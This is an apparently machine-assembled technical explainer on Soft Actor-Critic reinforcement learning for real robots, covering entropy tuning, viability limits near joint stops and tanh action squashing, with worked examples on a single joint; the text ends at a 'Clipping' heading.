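# Soft Actor-Critic under Hard Physical Limits: Entropy, Replay and the Risks of Learning on Real Machines

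## Control, physical limits and learning by trial

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for machines whose commands vary continuously, such as the torque of a motor. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Google Brain introduced it in 2018. SAC rewards a controller both for doing its task and for keeping its commands varied, and the algorithm learns from stored experience. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues used it to teach a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk. The robot needed about 400 attempts and two hours of practice, without a simulator or earlier training.

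This kind of learning works by trial, and trials on a physical machine can damage it. Motors heat up, gears wear, and a joint that reaches the end of its travel at speed can break.

### The basic terms, on one joint

A single arm joint is enough to illustrate the basic terms. Its inertia is 0.5 kg m², its motor can apply up to 10 N m of torque in either direction, and a mechanical stop blocks the joint at 1.0 rad. A computer sends the motor 50 torque commands a second, and the motor holds each torque for 0.02 s. The example ignores gravity and friction.

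The *state* is the information the controller needs about the machine at a given moment, here the joint's angle and speed. The *action* is the command, here a torque. After each action, the joint moves to a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. If the task is to hold the joint at 0.9 rad, the reward might be the negative of the joint's distance from 0.9 rad. A *transition* consists of the state, action, reward and next state.

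What the controller tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb of γ = 1 − 1/T for a controller that should look about T steps ahead. A discount of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps, or two seconds of the joint's motion. With that discount, a reward ten steps away still counts for 90 per cent of its value.

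The *policy*, or actor, is a neural network that maps the measured state to a probability distribution over torque commands, from which the controller samples during training. A second network, the *critic* or Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from applying a given torque in a given state and then following the policy. Training improves the critic's predictions and shifts the policy towards torques with higher predicted returns. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point, after which a person or a mechanism must return the joint to a starting state.

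An on-policy algorithm, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains only on transitions that its current policy has recently generated. An off-policy algorithm can also reuse transitions from earlier or different policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies SAC as off-policy.

### Three different limits

An *action limit* bounds the command, so the torque here must lie between −10 and +10 N m. A *state limit* bounds a property of the machine's state, such as an angle, a temperature or a speed. This joint must stay below 1.0 rad at every step. A *limit on average cost* is looser. It assigns a cost to each step and requires the expected total over an episode to stay within a set limit.

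Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven mathematical versions of "safe". With c for the cost of a step and ξ for the threshold, two of them matter most here:

- average cost: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ
- a limit that holds at every step: P[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1 for all t

Constraint names in this literature are misleading. The survey's "state constraint" caps the *expected discounted number* of visits to unsafe states, so any budget above zero permits some visits. For example, a budget of 0.1 collisions with the stop per episode, without discounting, allows an average of one collision every ten episodes, or 40 over the roughly 400 episodes the Minitaur needed.

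Averages suit some quantities. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives the example of total energy consumption, where low use in one period offsets high use in another. Some analyses go further and sum violations across episodes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) points out that a learner can then alternate between breaking the limit and staying well inside it, and still finish with a total violation of zero. That total can hide damage to a machine, because a gentle episode does not repair a gear stripped in an earlier one.

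A limit on average cost can also limit the probability of any unsafe step, if the cost is chosen well. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step, over T+1 steps. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping its expectation at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, so the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. The guarantee is exact without discounting and slightly weaker with it. The remaining risk accumulates over episodes. If δ is 0.001 per episode, the chance of at least one collision in 400 independent episodes can be as high as 33 per cent.

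*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes methods that satisfy a limit once training has converged from methods that satisfy it during training. Protecting a real machine requires the second kind, because hitting a mechanical stop can do as much damage early in training as late.

Of the three limits, only the action limit can be enforced by a fixed rule applied to one command at a time. Software can check the torque before sending it and reduce a 14 N m command to 10 N m without using the joint's angle or speed. A limit on an average depends on how the policy behaves over whole runs, so no single command determines whether it is met. A state limit applies at each moment, but the state also depends on earlier commands.

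A cap on each command doesn't limit how long a load lasts, so a motor can still overheat. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot for learning research and put a heavy load on its low-cost version. The joints stalled while the motors kept pushing down, and after about 30 minutes one knee motor reached its 72 °C cutoff and shut down.

### Stopping distance and viable states

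Momentum has the same effect on the example joint, only faster. Full torque slows the joint at 10 / 0.5 = 20 rad/s², so from speed v it travels v² / 40 before coming to rest. At 4 rad/s that is 0.4 rad, which takes 0.2 s or ten commands. With the stop at 1.0 rad, full braking must therefore begin by 0.6 rad, because after that no permitted sequence of commands can keep the joint from hitting the stop. If the joint is still moving at 4 rad/s when it reaches 0.7 rad, it hits the stop at 2 rad/s even under full braking.

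| Speed towards the stop | Stopping distance | Last angle at which full braking suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 0.025 rad | 0.975 rad |
| 2 rad/s | 0.1 rad | 0.9 rad |
| 4 rad/s | 0.4 rad | 0.6 rad |
| 6 rad/s | 0.9 rad | 0.1 rad |

Checking only the next position would detect the problem far too late. At 4 rad/s under full braking, the joint moves 0.076 rad per command, so a one-step check would not detect it until the joint reached about 0.92 rad.

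A *viable state* is one from which some sequence of allowed commands keeps the machine within its limits indefinitely. For the joint at angle q, moving towards the stop, the viable states are those with v ≤ √(40(1 − q)). The set of all viable states is the *viability kernel*. According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a trajectory can stay inside the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes viable states from merely *feasible* ones, which satisfy every limit at the present moment. The joint at 0.7 rad and 4 rad/s is feasible but not viable.

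Definitions of viability differ when outcomes are random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that the machine can avoid failure forever with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability over a finite horizon, which is easier to work with but depends on the horizon being long enough. For example, at 0.65 rad and 4 rad/s the joint will hit the stop even under full braking, but only after about 0.13 s. A test covering only the next five commands, or 0.1 s, would classify that state as viable.

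Checking each command on its own is enough, however, if the designer already knows which torques preserve viability in which states. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) treats this check as necessary and sufficient for a safe policy.

At 0.55 rad and 4 rad/s, the joint is in a viable state. If it coasts for one command, it reaches 0.63 rad at the same speed and can no longer brake in time to stay within its position limit. To remain viable, it must brake with at least about 3.7 N m, so the acceptable torques run from −10 to −3.7 N m. At 0.1 rad and 1 rad/s, the whole range from −10 to +10 N m is acceptable. The check handles one command at a time, but its bounds change with the state and account for the entire braking manoeuvre. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) computes similar bounds by finding the highest acceleration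 after which a joint can still reach its position limit with zero speed.

Commercial arms have a similar rule. In Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, the permitted speed towards a joint limit is the square root of twice a set deceleration times the remaining distance, minus a fixed offset and subject to an overall cap. Joint 5 of the company's Research 3 arm has a torque limit of 12 N m, close to the example's 10. At 0.4 rad from its position limit, the formula allows about 3.1 rad/s. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) also lists stopping times and distances for individual joints in an appendix, as reference data for planners.

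*VRA* (2026) shows that the deceleration an electric motor can deliver within its voltage limit varies with joint speed, so a constant such as 20 rad/s² does not describe real braking accurately. Some hazards, such as an arm striking itself, have no simple formula. For this case, Zhang and colleagues simulated full braking from 3 million combinations of position and speed, labelled each by whether the arm collided before stopping, and trained a network on the labels. It classified 99.27 per cent of test cases correctly. The labels are cautious in one respect, since they reject a state where braking fails even if swerving would work, but the network's errors are not guaranteed to be on the cautious side.

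### What changes on a real machine

A simulated collision only ends the episode, and the program returns the joint to its starting angle and continues. *Leave no Trace* (2017) observes that on a real machine, a bad policy can reach a state from which no further learning is possible, and data collection stops while the robot waits for a person to reset it. Resetting can be as hard as the task itself. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of screwing a cap onto a bottle, where someone must unscrew the cap before the next attempt, and notes that welding and cutting cannot be undone.

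Experimenters therefore avoid manual resets where they can. Haarnoja and colleagues attached a small motor to a valve so that it could return to a random position after each attempt by a robotic hand, but a person had to reset the Minitaur whenever it fell or wandered too far. Lupu and colleagues had their robot walk back and forth inside a circle of 0.3 m radius, reversing the rewarded direction whenever it crossed the edge. They still had to pause trials to free its legs from the cables.

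Simulators also run many copies at once. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 SAC policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours on the robot, for a total of about 30,000 robot-hours. On hardware, they ran five 80-minute SAC trials on each of two versions of the robot.

The machine changes during those trials. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet, and its walking ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which altered the friction under it. A leg broke during one learning trial. The team repaired it within ten minutes because they had designed the robot for quick repair, with 3D-printed parts and oversized motors. More delicate equipment cannot be repaired so easily. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times to learn.

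Delay is easier to overlook. Lupu and colleagues found that their cheaper motor responded one time step late, which their simulator did not model. At 4 rad/s, the example joint travels 0.08 rad during one step of delay if it coasts, so the last safe braking point moves from 0.6 to 0.52 rad. Delay also means that the latest measurement no longer describes the full state, because commands already sent have yet to take effect. For the Minitaur, Haarnoja and colleagues built the state from the current and past five observations and actions.

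Haarnoja and Levine (2019), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, listed four requirements for learning on real robots: learning from few samples, having few settings to tune, reusing data already collected, and not damaging the hardware through learning and exploration. They wanted smooth exploration because jerky motion wears out mechanisms, and they warned that repeated falls by an untrained walking policy will eventually damage the robot. They dealt with falls mainly by learning quickly, since a shorter run contains fewer of them. This reduces the number of dangerous trials but does not limit the damage any one of them can do.

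## How Soft Actor-Critic weighs reward against randomness

The random commands in SAC's trials follow from the quantity it maximises. Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise the expected return alone. SAC adds a bonus to each reward for the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its commands in that state:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

H(π(·|s)) = E[ −log π(a|s) ]

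Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The temperature α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving α. As α approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary expected return.

With two possible actions, entropy is 0 when the policy always picks the same one and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when both are equally likely. Torque varies continuously, so for the example joint π(a|s) is a probability density. A density can exceed 1, which makes its logarithm positive and can make the entropy negative. If torques from −10 to +10 N m are scaled to run from −1 to +1, a policy that spreads its commands evenly over the whole range has a density of ½ and an entropy of 0.69. Spreading them evenly over a band only 2 N m wide raises the density to 5 and lowers the entropy to −1.61. Negative entropy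 therefore means that the distribution is fairly narrow, but the policy can still be random.

### From imitation to control

The objective grew out of research on imitation. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) addressed how to infer the goals behind demonstrated behaviour. Many probability distributions over sequences of decisions can match the same demonstrations on average, and the maximum-entropy principle selects the one that assumes the least beyond them. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the principle to settings where information arrives step by step, as it does for a controller. Both 2018 SAC papers cite the thesis for their objective.

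*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) then introduced soft Q-learning, which uses neural networks to apply the objective to continuous commands. One network learns the Q-function of the best maximum-entropy policy, and a second learns to draw commands from that policy. The method's convergence depends on how accurately the second network does this.

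Haarnoja and Levine published the first SAC paper with Aurick Zhou and Pieter Abbeel in January 2018. SAC's critic evaluates the controller's current policy, so the theory no longer requires the actor to reproduce the ideal distribution exactly. In December 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues removed the January version's extra value network and added automatic temperature tuning. Most current implementations follow the December version.

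### Soft values

Values that include the entropy bonus carry the label "soft". Let V(s) be the expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the same total once the controller has already chosen action a. The entropy bonus for the current state is the same whichever action the controller drew, so Q leaves it out and V puts it back:

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ], with a drawn from the policy

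Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ], where s′ is the next state

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, describe the same split by where two sums start. Inside Q, the sum of rewards starts at the current step and the sum of entropies starts one step later. The algorithm includes the current step's entropy when it updates the actor.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the soft Bellman backup, a rule for improving an estimate of Q:

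Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Each exact backup, applied to every state and action, multiplies the largest error in Q by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 10 falls to at most 3.7 after 100 backups.

Because the backup includes future entropy in Q, the actor's choice depends on later randomness as well as the randomness available now. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues contrast this with Boltzmann exploration, which raises entropy at the current step without steering towards states that allow more entropy later. If one action leads to states where entropy is higher by 1 at every later step, it gains 99α at this discount, or about 20 units of reward at α = 0.2. Whether this draws a controller away from physical limits depends on where the high-entropy states lie.

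### The ideal policy and the actor's approximation

Suppose Q is known and only the policy in one state remains to be chosen. The best policy there maximises E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]. Rearranging this expression gives

E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ] = α log Z(s) − α KL( π(·|s) ‖ p(·|s) )

p(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q/α) over all actions, or the integral for torques, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected value under π of log π − log p. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is p, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). Its value is α log Z(s), a softened maximum that approaches the highest Q-value as α approaches zero, provided that Q is smooth when actions are continuous.

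For any two actions, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((Q₁ − Q₂)/α). Suppose the joint has only two commands available in some state, and one has a Q-value 1 lower than the other. The probability of the worse command is 1/(1 + exp(1/α)):

| Temperature α | Probability of the worse command | Frequency at 50 commands a second in that state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | about 13 times a second |
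| 0.2 | 0.007 | about once every 3 seconds |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | about once every 7 minutes |

The ideal policy includes this randomness, so longer training does not remove it. If the two commands have Q-values of 0 and −1 and α is 1, the ideal policy loses 0.27 in Q on average but gains 0.58 in entropy, for a total of 0.31. Always choosing the better command gives a total of 0.

A larger gap makes the worse command rarer. At α = 0.2, a gap of 2.8 reduces its probability to one in a million. No finite gap reduces it to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. When torque is continuous, every range of permitted torques, however harmful, also has a nonzero probability.

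Adding 100 to every Q-value in a state leaves the policy unchanged, because only the differences between Q-values affect it. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) point out that these differences can be small compared with the values themselves, which makes them hard for a network to resolve. The temperature magnifies the problem. At α = 0.2, an error of 0.2 in the gap between two commands' Q-values can raise the worse command's probability from 0.007 to 0.018. Kleuker and colleagues trained critics to predict the differences directly, but this did not improve returns across their fourteen simulated tasks.

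SAC cannot usually draw from exp(Q/α) exactly. Its actor is a network that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, and a tanh function then squeezes each sample into the permitted range. Training picks the Gaussian closest to the ideal policy by minimising the KL divergence. Multiplying the divergence by α and dropping log Z(s), which the actor cannot affect, leaves the actor's loss:

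E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) ]

If Q falls by ½k(a − a*)² as the command a moves away from its best value a*, where k measures how sharply Q is peaked, then exp(Q/α) is exactly a Gaussian, apart from the torque limits. It is centred on a* with standard deviation √(α/k). The policy is therefore nearly deterministic where a small change in torque greatly reduces the return, and noisy where the change has little effect.

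A single Gaussian fits less well when the ideal policy has two peaks, as it does if −8 and +8 N m are both good commands and 0 is bad. A Gaussian broad enough to cover both peaks would draw many commands near zero, which the KL divergence penalises heavily. Training therefore tends to settle on one peak, and the actor mostly varies one command around its centre. Both SAC papers list the ability to capture several near-optimal behaviours among the objective's advantages, but this applies more to the ideal policy than to a Gaussian actor.

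### One full iteration

SAC trains the actor, two critics and the temperature. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic, called a *target network*, and a replay buffer of past transitions. In Haarnoja and colleagues' experiments, each network had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the buffer held a million transitions.

An iteration begins on the machine with the joint at, say, 0.5 rad and moving at 1 rad/s towards its goal of 0.9 rad. The actor outputs a mean of 2 N m and a standard deviation of 0.9 N m. A random draw half a standard deviation above the mean gives a command of 2.45 N m. After 0.02 s the joint is at 0.521 rad, 0.38 rad short of the goal, and the reward is −0.38. The algorithm stores this transition in the buffer.

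It then draws a batch of 256 stored transitions at random. For each one, the current actor samples a fresh action a′ for the stored next state, and both target networks estimate its Q-value. The critics' new training target uses the smaller estimate:

y = r + γ( min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) )

Suppose the two estimates are −20 and −21, α is 0.2 and the log density of a′ is 1. For the transition above, y is −0.38 + 0.99 × (−21 − 0.2), or about −21.4. Each critic then takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and y.

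The larger estimate would have given a target of −20.4. SAC uses the smaller one because the actor is trained to choose commands with high Q-values, and some of those values are overestimates. A single critic would carry these errors into the targets for earlier states. Two critics with separate starting weights are less likely to overestimate the same command. On a physical machine, an overestimate is also directly harmful because the actor will try the overrated torque.

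The case for two critics is more empirical than theoretical. SAC learned to control a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but Haarnoja, Levine and their co-authors found that two sped up training considerably. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates can also make the result too low. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, got better results by averaging the estimates than by taking the minimum. They also used layer normalisation, a technique for stabilising networks, in their critics, and they cite earlier evidence that taking the minimum works badly with it.

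The actor outputs μ(s) and σ(s), and the algorithm writes each command as a = μ(s) + σ(s)ε, where ε is a random number from a standard Gaussian. This step, called *reparameterisation*, keeps the randomness in ε, which does not depend on the network's weights. The algorithm can therefore calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the command and, from the critic's slope, how that would alter the predicted return.

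For example, the critics may predict a higher return for slightly more torque than 2.45 N m. The update then raises the mean and tends to raise the standard deviation σ, because this sample was above the mean. The entropy term also raises σ, with strength α/σ. For the peaked Q-function described earlier, the critic lowers σ with an average strength of kσ, so the two effects balance at σ = √(α/k). The likelihood-ratio estimator, another common method, does not use the critic's slope, but its gradient estimates are noisier.

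The temperature then rises if the policy's average entropy is below the target entropy and falls if it is above. Finally, each target network moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards its critic. At that rate, half of an old weight's influence remains after about 138 updates, or 2.8 s at one update per command. The delay matters because the critics train on targets that depend on their own earlier predictions. In the first SAC paper's tests on a simulated four-legged robot, fast-moving targets could make training unstable and slow ones delayed learning.

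By default, SAC repeats the whole cycle once for every command sent to the machine. After training, an operator normally replaces the random draw with the mean action. This usually raised the return in the January tests, although the mean action is not always the command that maximizes return.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The first SAC paper proves that *soft policy iteration*, an idealised procedure that alternates between two steps, converges. The evaluation step applies the soft backup until Q is exact for the current policy. The improvement step then sets the policy in every state to the closest available match to exp(Q/α).

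Policy improvement never makes the policy worse. The old policy is always among the available choices, so the new one must do at least as well on E[Q − α log π] in each state. Applying the backup repeatedly extends this comparison from one step to the whole future, so no soft Q-value can fall from one round to the next. Because rewards and entropies have upper limits, the values must level off. The policy's soft Q-values are then at least as high as those of any other policy in the permitted class, for every state and action.

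The theorem assumes a finite number of actions. With n actions, entropy lies between 0 and ln n, but the entropy of a continuous distribution falls towards minus infinity as the distribution narrows. Rounding the joint's torque to steps of 0.1 N m would give 201 actions and satisfy the assumption. An arm with seven such joints would have about 10¹⁶ combinations of torques, too many to store in a table.

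SAC with neural networks departs from the theorem in other ways. It takes one gradient step where the proof requires complete policy evaluation and an exact optimum, and it uses only sampled transitions. The temperature changes during training, while the theorem assumes it is fixed. The proof also improves the policy in each state separately, but a network shares its weights across states, so an update that improves the command in one state can worsen it in another.

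Later theory fills some of these gaps, but none of the following results covers SAC as engineers run it on machines with continuous states and actions. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) proves that a soft actor-critic with a gradually vanishing entropy weight converges to stationary points, but gives only a partial result on whether those points are optimal. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) covers critics that are linear in their parameters and leaves continuous states and actions as an open problem. For finite actions, *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (Ma, 2023) shows that SAC and soft Q-learning reach the same solution in the limit. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that, in the tabular case, the error of two related actor updates shrinks in proportion to 1/K after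 K iterations.

The case for the neural version is therefore experimental. On the 21-dimensional humanoid, Haarnoja, Levine and their co-authors compared five training runs of SAC with five of a deterministic variant with fixed exploration noise and no entropy bonus. The SAC runs gave similar results, while the deterministic runs varied widely. This supports the claim that SAC's stochastic, entropy-maximising policy stabilises training, but neither the experiment nor the theorem limits what the machine does during training. The theorem compares policies by their entropy-augmented return, and a policy can be optimal by that measure and still break a state limit.

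### Tuning the temperature

In the January version, a person had to set the balance between reward and entropy for each task by scaling the rewards, which is equivalent to setting α to one divided by the scale. A scale of 5, or α = 0.2, worked for four simulated tasks, but two humanoid tasks needed scales of 20 and 10. When the scale was too small, the policy became almost uniform and failed to exploit the reward. When the scale was too large, the policy learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution.

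Haarnoja and colleagues replaced this choice with a constraint. Their new problem maximises the return alone, on the condition that the policy's average entropy at every step t is at least a set value H̄:

maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H̄

The derivation starts from the last step of an episode, when only one decision remains. It introduces a multiplier α ≥ 0, which acts as a price on missing entropy:

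L(π, α) = E[ r(s, a) ] + α( E[ −log π(a|s) ] − H̄ )

For a fixed α, H̄ only adds a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the maximum-entropy policy at temperature α. Minimising L over α then finds the right temperature. This raises α when entropy is below H̄, because the bracket is negative, and lowers α towards zero when entropy is above H̄. Solving this *dual problem* gives the same answer as solving the original one, because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and entropy is concave. The same argument applies to each earlier step of the episode, working backwards, with the soft Q-value accounting for later rewards and entropy.

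SAC approximates this solution with a single α and one gradient step per iteration on

J(α) = α( E[ −log π(a|s) ] − H̄ )

The gradient is the current entropy minus the target. With an entropy of −1.5 and a target of −1, it is −0.5, so gradient descent raises α. The guarantee for this kind of alternating update requires convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the update still worked in practice. Although H̄ is formally a minimum, it usually acts as a target. When the controller observes the full state, a deterministic policy can achieve the highest return, so keeping more randomness than the minimum brings no gain in return.

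Tuning α makes the policy insensitive to the overall size of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the tuned policy unchanged. In the two-command example with α fixed at 1, widening the gap from 1 to 10 cuts the probability of the worse command from 0.27 to 0.00005. If tuning instead holds the entropy at 0.58 and this is the only state, α rises from 1 to 10 and the probability returns to 0.27. In a task with many states, one state has less influence on α, so widening the gap in that state alone does make the worse command rarer.

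### One average, many noise levels

The constraint applies to an average over states because different states need different amounts of randomness. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted the policy to explore more where the best action is uncertain and to stay nearly deterministic where good and bad actions are clearly distinct. A single temperature α produces both behaviors through the formula σ = √(α/k).

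Suppose the joint spends half its time in state A, where Q is sharply peaked with k = 16, and half in state B, where k = 1. A target entropy of −1 leads to α ≈ 0.032. The standard deviation of the torque is then about 0.45 N m in A and 1.8 N m in B, and the two entropies average to −1. If further training sharpens the peak in A to k = 64, the average entropy drops and the tuning doubles α to compensate. Although Q in B is unchanged, the noise there rises to 2.5 N m, while the noise in A falls to 0.3 N m.

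The noise in each state therefore depends on the shape of the critic's estimate there and on conditions in every other state. Distance from the mechanical stop affects the noise only if the critic has learned that a wrong torque near the stop lowers the return. Before the joint has hit the stop, the critic may have no data showing this, and the policy can be as noisy there as anywhere else. Even the average is approximate on the machine, because SAC computes it over states from the replay buffer, including some that the current policy no longer visits.

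The December derivation averages entropy over states, which does not fit Zhan and colleagues' criticism that the tuning forces the same entropy on every state. They also object that the critic's training targets shift whenever α changes. With an entropy of −1 at every step and a discount of 0.99, the entropy part of Q is −19.8 at α = 0.2 and −9.9 at α = 0.1. A shift that is equal for all actions does not change the ideal policy, but the critic still has to relearn its values.

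Their alternative trains one critic for reward and another for future entropy, with no temperature in either, and constrains the discounted entropy of the whole trajectory. Adding it to an existing algorithm related to SAC raised the average final return from 10,829 to 12,542 on a simulated humanoid and from 7,086 to 8,640 on a four-legged robot, over five runs each. The cause of the improvement is less clear. For the humanoid, Zhan and colleagues also made the entropy budget 20 times as negative, because overly random actions made the robot fall. Taken literally, that budget allows almost no noise. The four-legged robot improved with the standard budget. In a long steady run, the standard budget imposes the same average entropy as SAC's own constraint, so the separate critics may explain more of the gain than the trajectory constraint does.

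Other engineers keep the automatic tuning but restrict it. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, stops α from falling below 0.018. This keeps some reward for randomness even when entropy is above its target. Seo and colleagues start α at 0.001 and cap the pre-tanh standard deviation because a high initial temperature sometimes caused too much exploration. In their humanoid simulations, automatic tuning consistently outperformed fixed temperatures.

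### Target entropy in newton metres

The December paper's appendix sets the default target entropy at minus the number of action dimensions, such as −6 for a simulated robot with six motors. That is −1 for each command. An engineer cannot read a torque from this number directly, but the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its standard deviation σ:

H = ½ ln(2πeσ²), so σ = exp(H) / √(2πe) ≈ 0.242 × exp(H)

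For H = −1, σ is about 0.089. SAC measures entropy on commands scaled from −1 to +1, so this is 8.9 per cent of the half-range. On the example joint, which has a half-range of 10 N m, σ is about 0.9 N m. The conversion is a good approximation when the mean lies well inside the range, where tanh hardly distorts the distribution.

The same target entropy of −1 produces more torque noise on a stronger motor. If the permitted range doubles to ±20 N m, the standard deviation doubles to 1.8 N m. The noise also depends on the scale used to measure entropy. For the original ±10 N m range, entropy measured in newton metres is higher by ln 10, or 2.3, than entropy on the scaled range. A program that applied the target of −1 to unscaled torques would therefore hold the standard deviation at 0.09 N m, a tenth of the intended amount.

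Recent work often departs from the default. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, choose a standard deviation and calculate the target entropy from it. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) also replaces the entropy target with a target standard deviation, which is easier to interpret and more consistent across tasks. A total entropy is harder to interpret because the standard deviation it implies depends on the number of commands. The underwater vehicle's total of −1.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 per cent of the half-range for a single command, but 18 per cent if six commands share it equally.

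The table converts several targets, assuming commands scaled from −1 to +1:

| Setting | Target entropy per command | Standard deviation, share of half-range | On the example joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues, default | −1 | 0.089 | 0.9 N m |
| Seo and colleagues, motion tracking | −0.5 | 0.147 | 1.5 N m |
| Kim and colleagues | −0.48 | 0.15 | 1.5 N m |
| Seo and colleagues, walking | 0 | 0.242 | 2.4 N m |

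Kim and colleagues tested standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.25 on four simulated robot tasks and found similar final scores across that range. On the example joint, these values correspond to 0.5 to 2.5 N m. The result suggests that an engineer could choose a lower standard deviation without losing much final performance, although their simulator ran 1,024 robots in parallel and supplied far more data than one machine can.

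The difference matters much more near a limit. At 0.55 rad and 4 rad/s, the joint needs at least about 3.7 N m of braking to remain in a viable state. Suppose the policy's mean command there is 5 N m of braking and the noise in that state equals the average. Then about 0.5 per cent of commands brake too weakly at a standard deviation of 0.5 N m, about 7 per cent at the default of 0.9 N m, and about 30 per cent at 2.5 N m.

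## Keeping commands inside actuator limits

The torque noise calculation above assumes a plain Gaussian policy, which is unbounded. If the example joint's policy has a mean of 8 N m and a standard deviation of 0.9 N m, about 1.3 per cent of its draws exceed the motor's 10 N m limit, or roughly two every three seconds. SAC prevents this by squeezing each draw into the permitted range.

### From a Gaussian sample to a torque

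For each command, the actor outputs μ and σ, and the algorithm draws u = μ + σε. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps u to a number a between −1 and 1. It is almost a straight line near zero and flattens towards both ends, so tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995. A final step stretches the result to the actuator's range, with the formula that *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) gives for SAC and similar policies:

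command = ½(max − min) × tanh(u) + ½(max + min)

The joint's torque command is 10 × tanh(u) N m. For a valve that opens from 0 to 100 per cent, u = 0 corresponds to 50 per cent, so an untrained network with outputs near zero would open the valve about halfway.

Squashing also changes the probability density, which SAC needs for its entropy bonus. A small interval du of Gaussian samples becomes an interval da of commands, and both must hold the same probability:

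π(a|s) da = N(u; μ, σ²) du

The slope of tanh is da/du = 1 − tanh²(u). Dividing by it and taking logarithms gives the correction, summed over the commands because tanh acts on each one separately:

log π(a|s) = log N(u; μ, σ²) − Σ log(1 − tanh²(uᵢ))

*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) gives the same formula. The correction raises the density near the limits, where tanh maps a wide range of u to a narrow band of torques. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the density on the scaled range is 1.9 at 7.6 N m, where u = μ, and 2.7 at 9.05 N m, where u is one standard deviation above μ.

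PPO can leave the correction out of its updates because it uses the ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to the same sample, and the correction is identical for both, so it cancels. SAC's objective includes the log-probability itself, so SAC has to keep the correction.

In single precision, tanh(u) rounds to exactly 1 once u exceeds about 9, so the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* adds a small constant inside the logarithm. Rewriting log(1 − tanh²(u)) as 2(log 2 − u − log(1 + e⁻²ᵘ)) avoids the problem without changing the value.

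### Clipping

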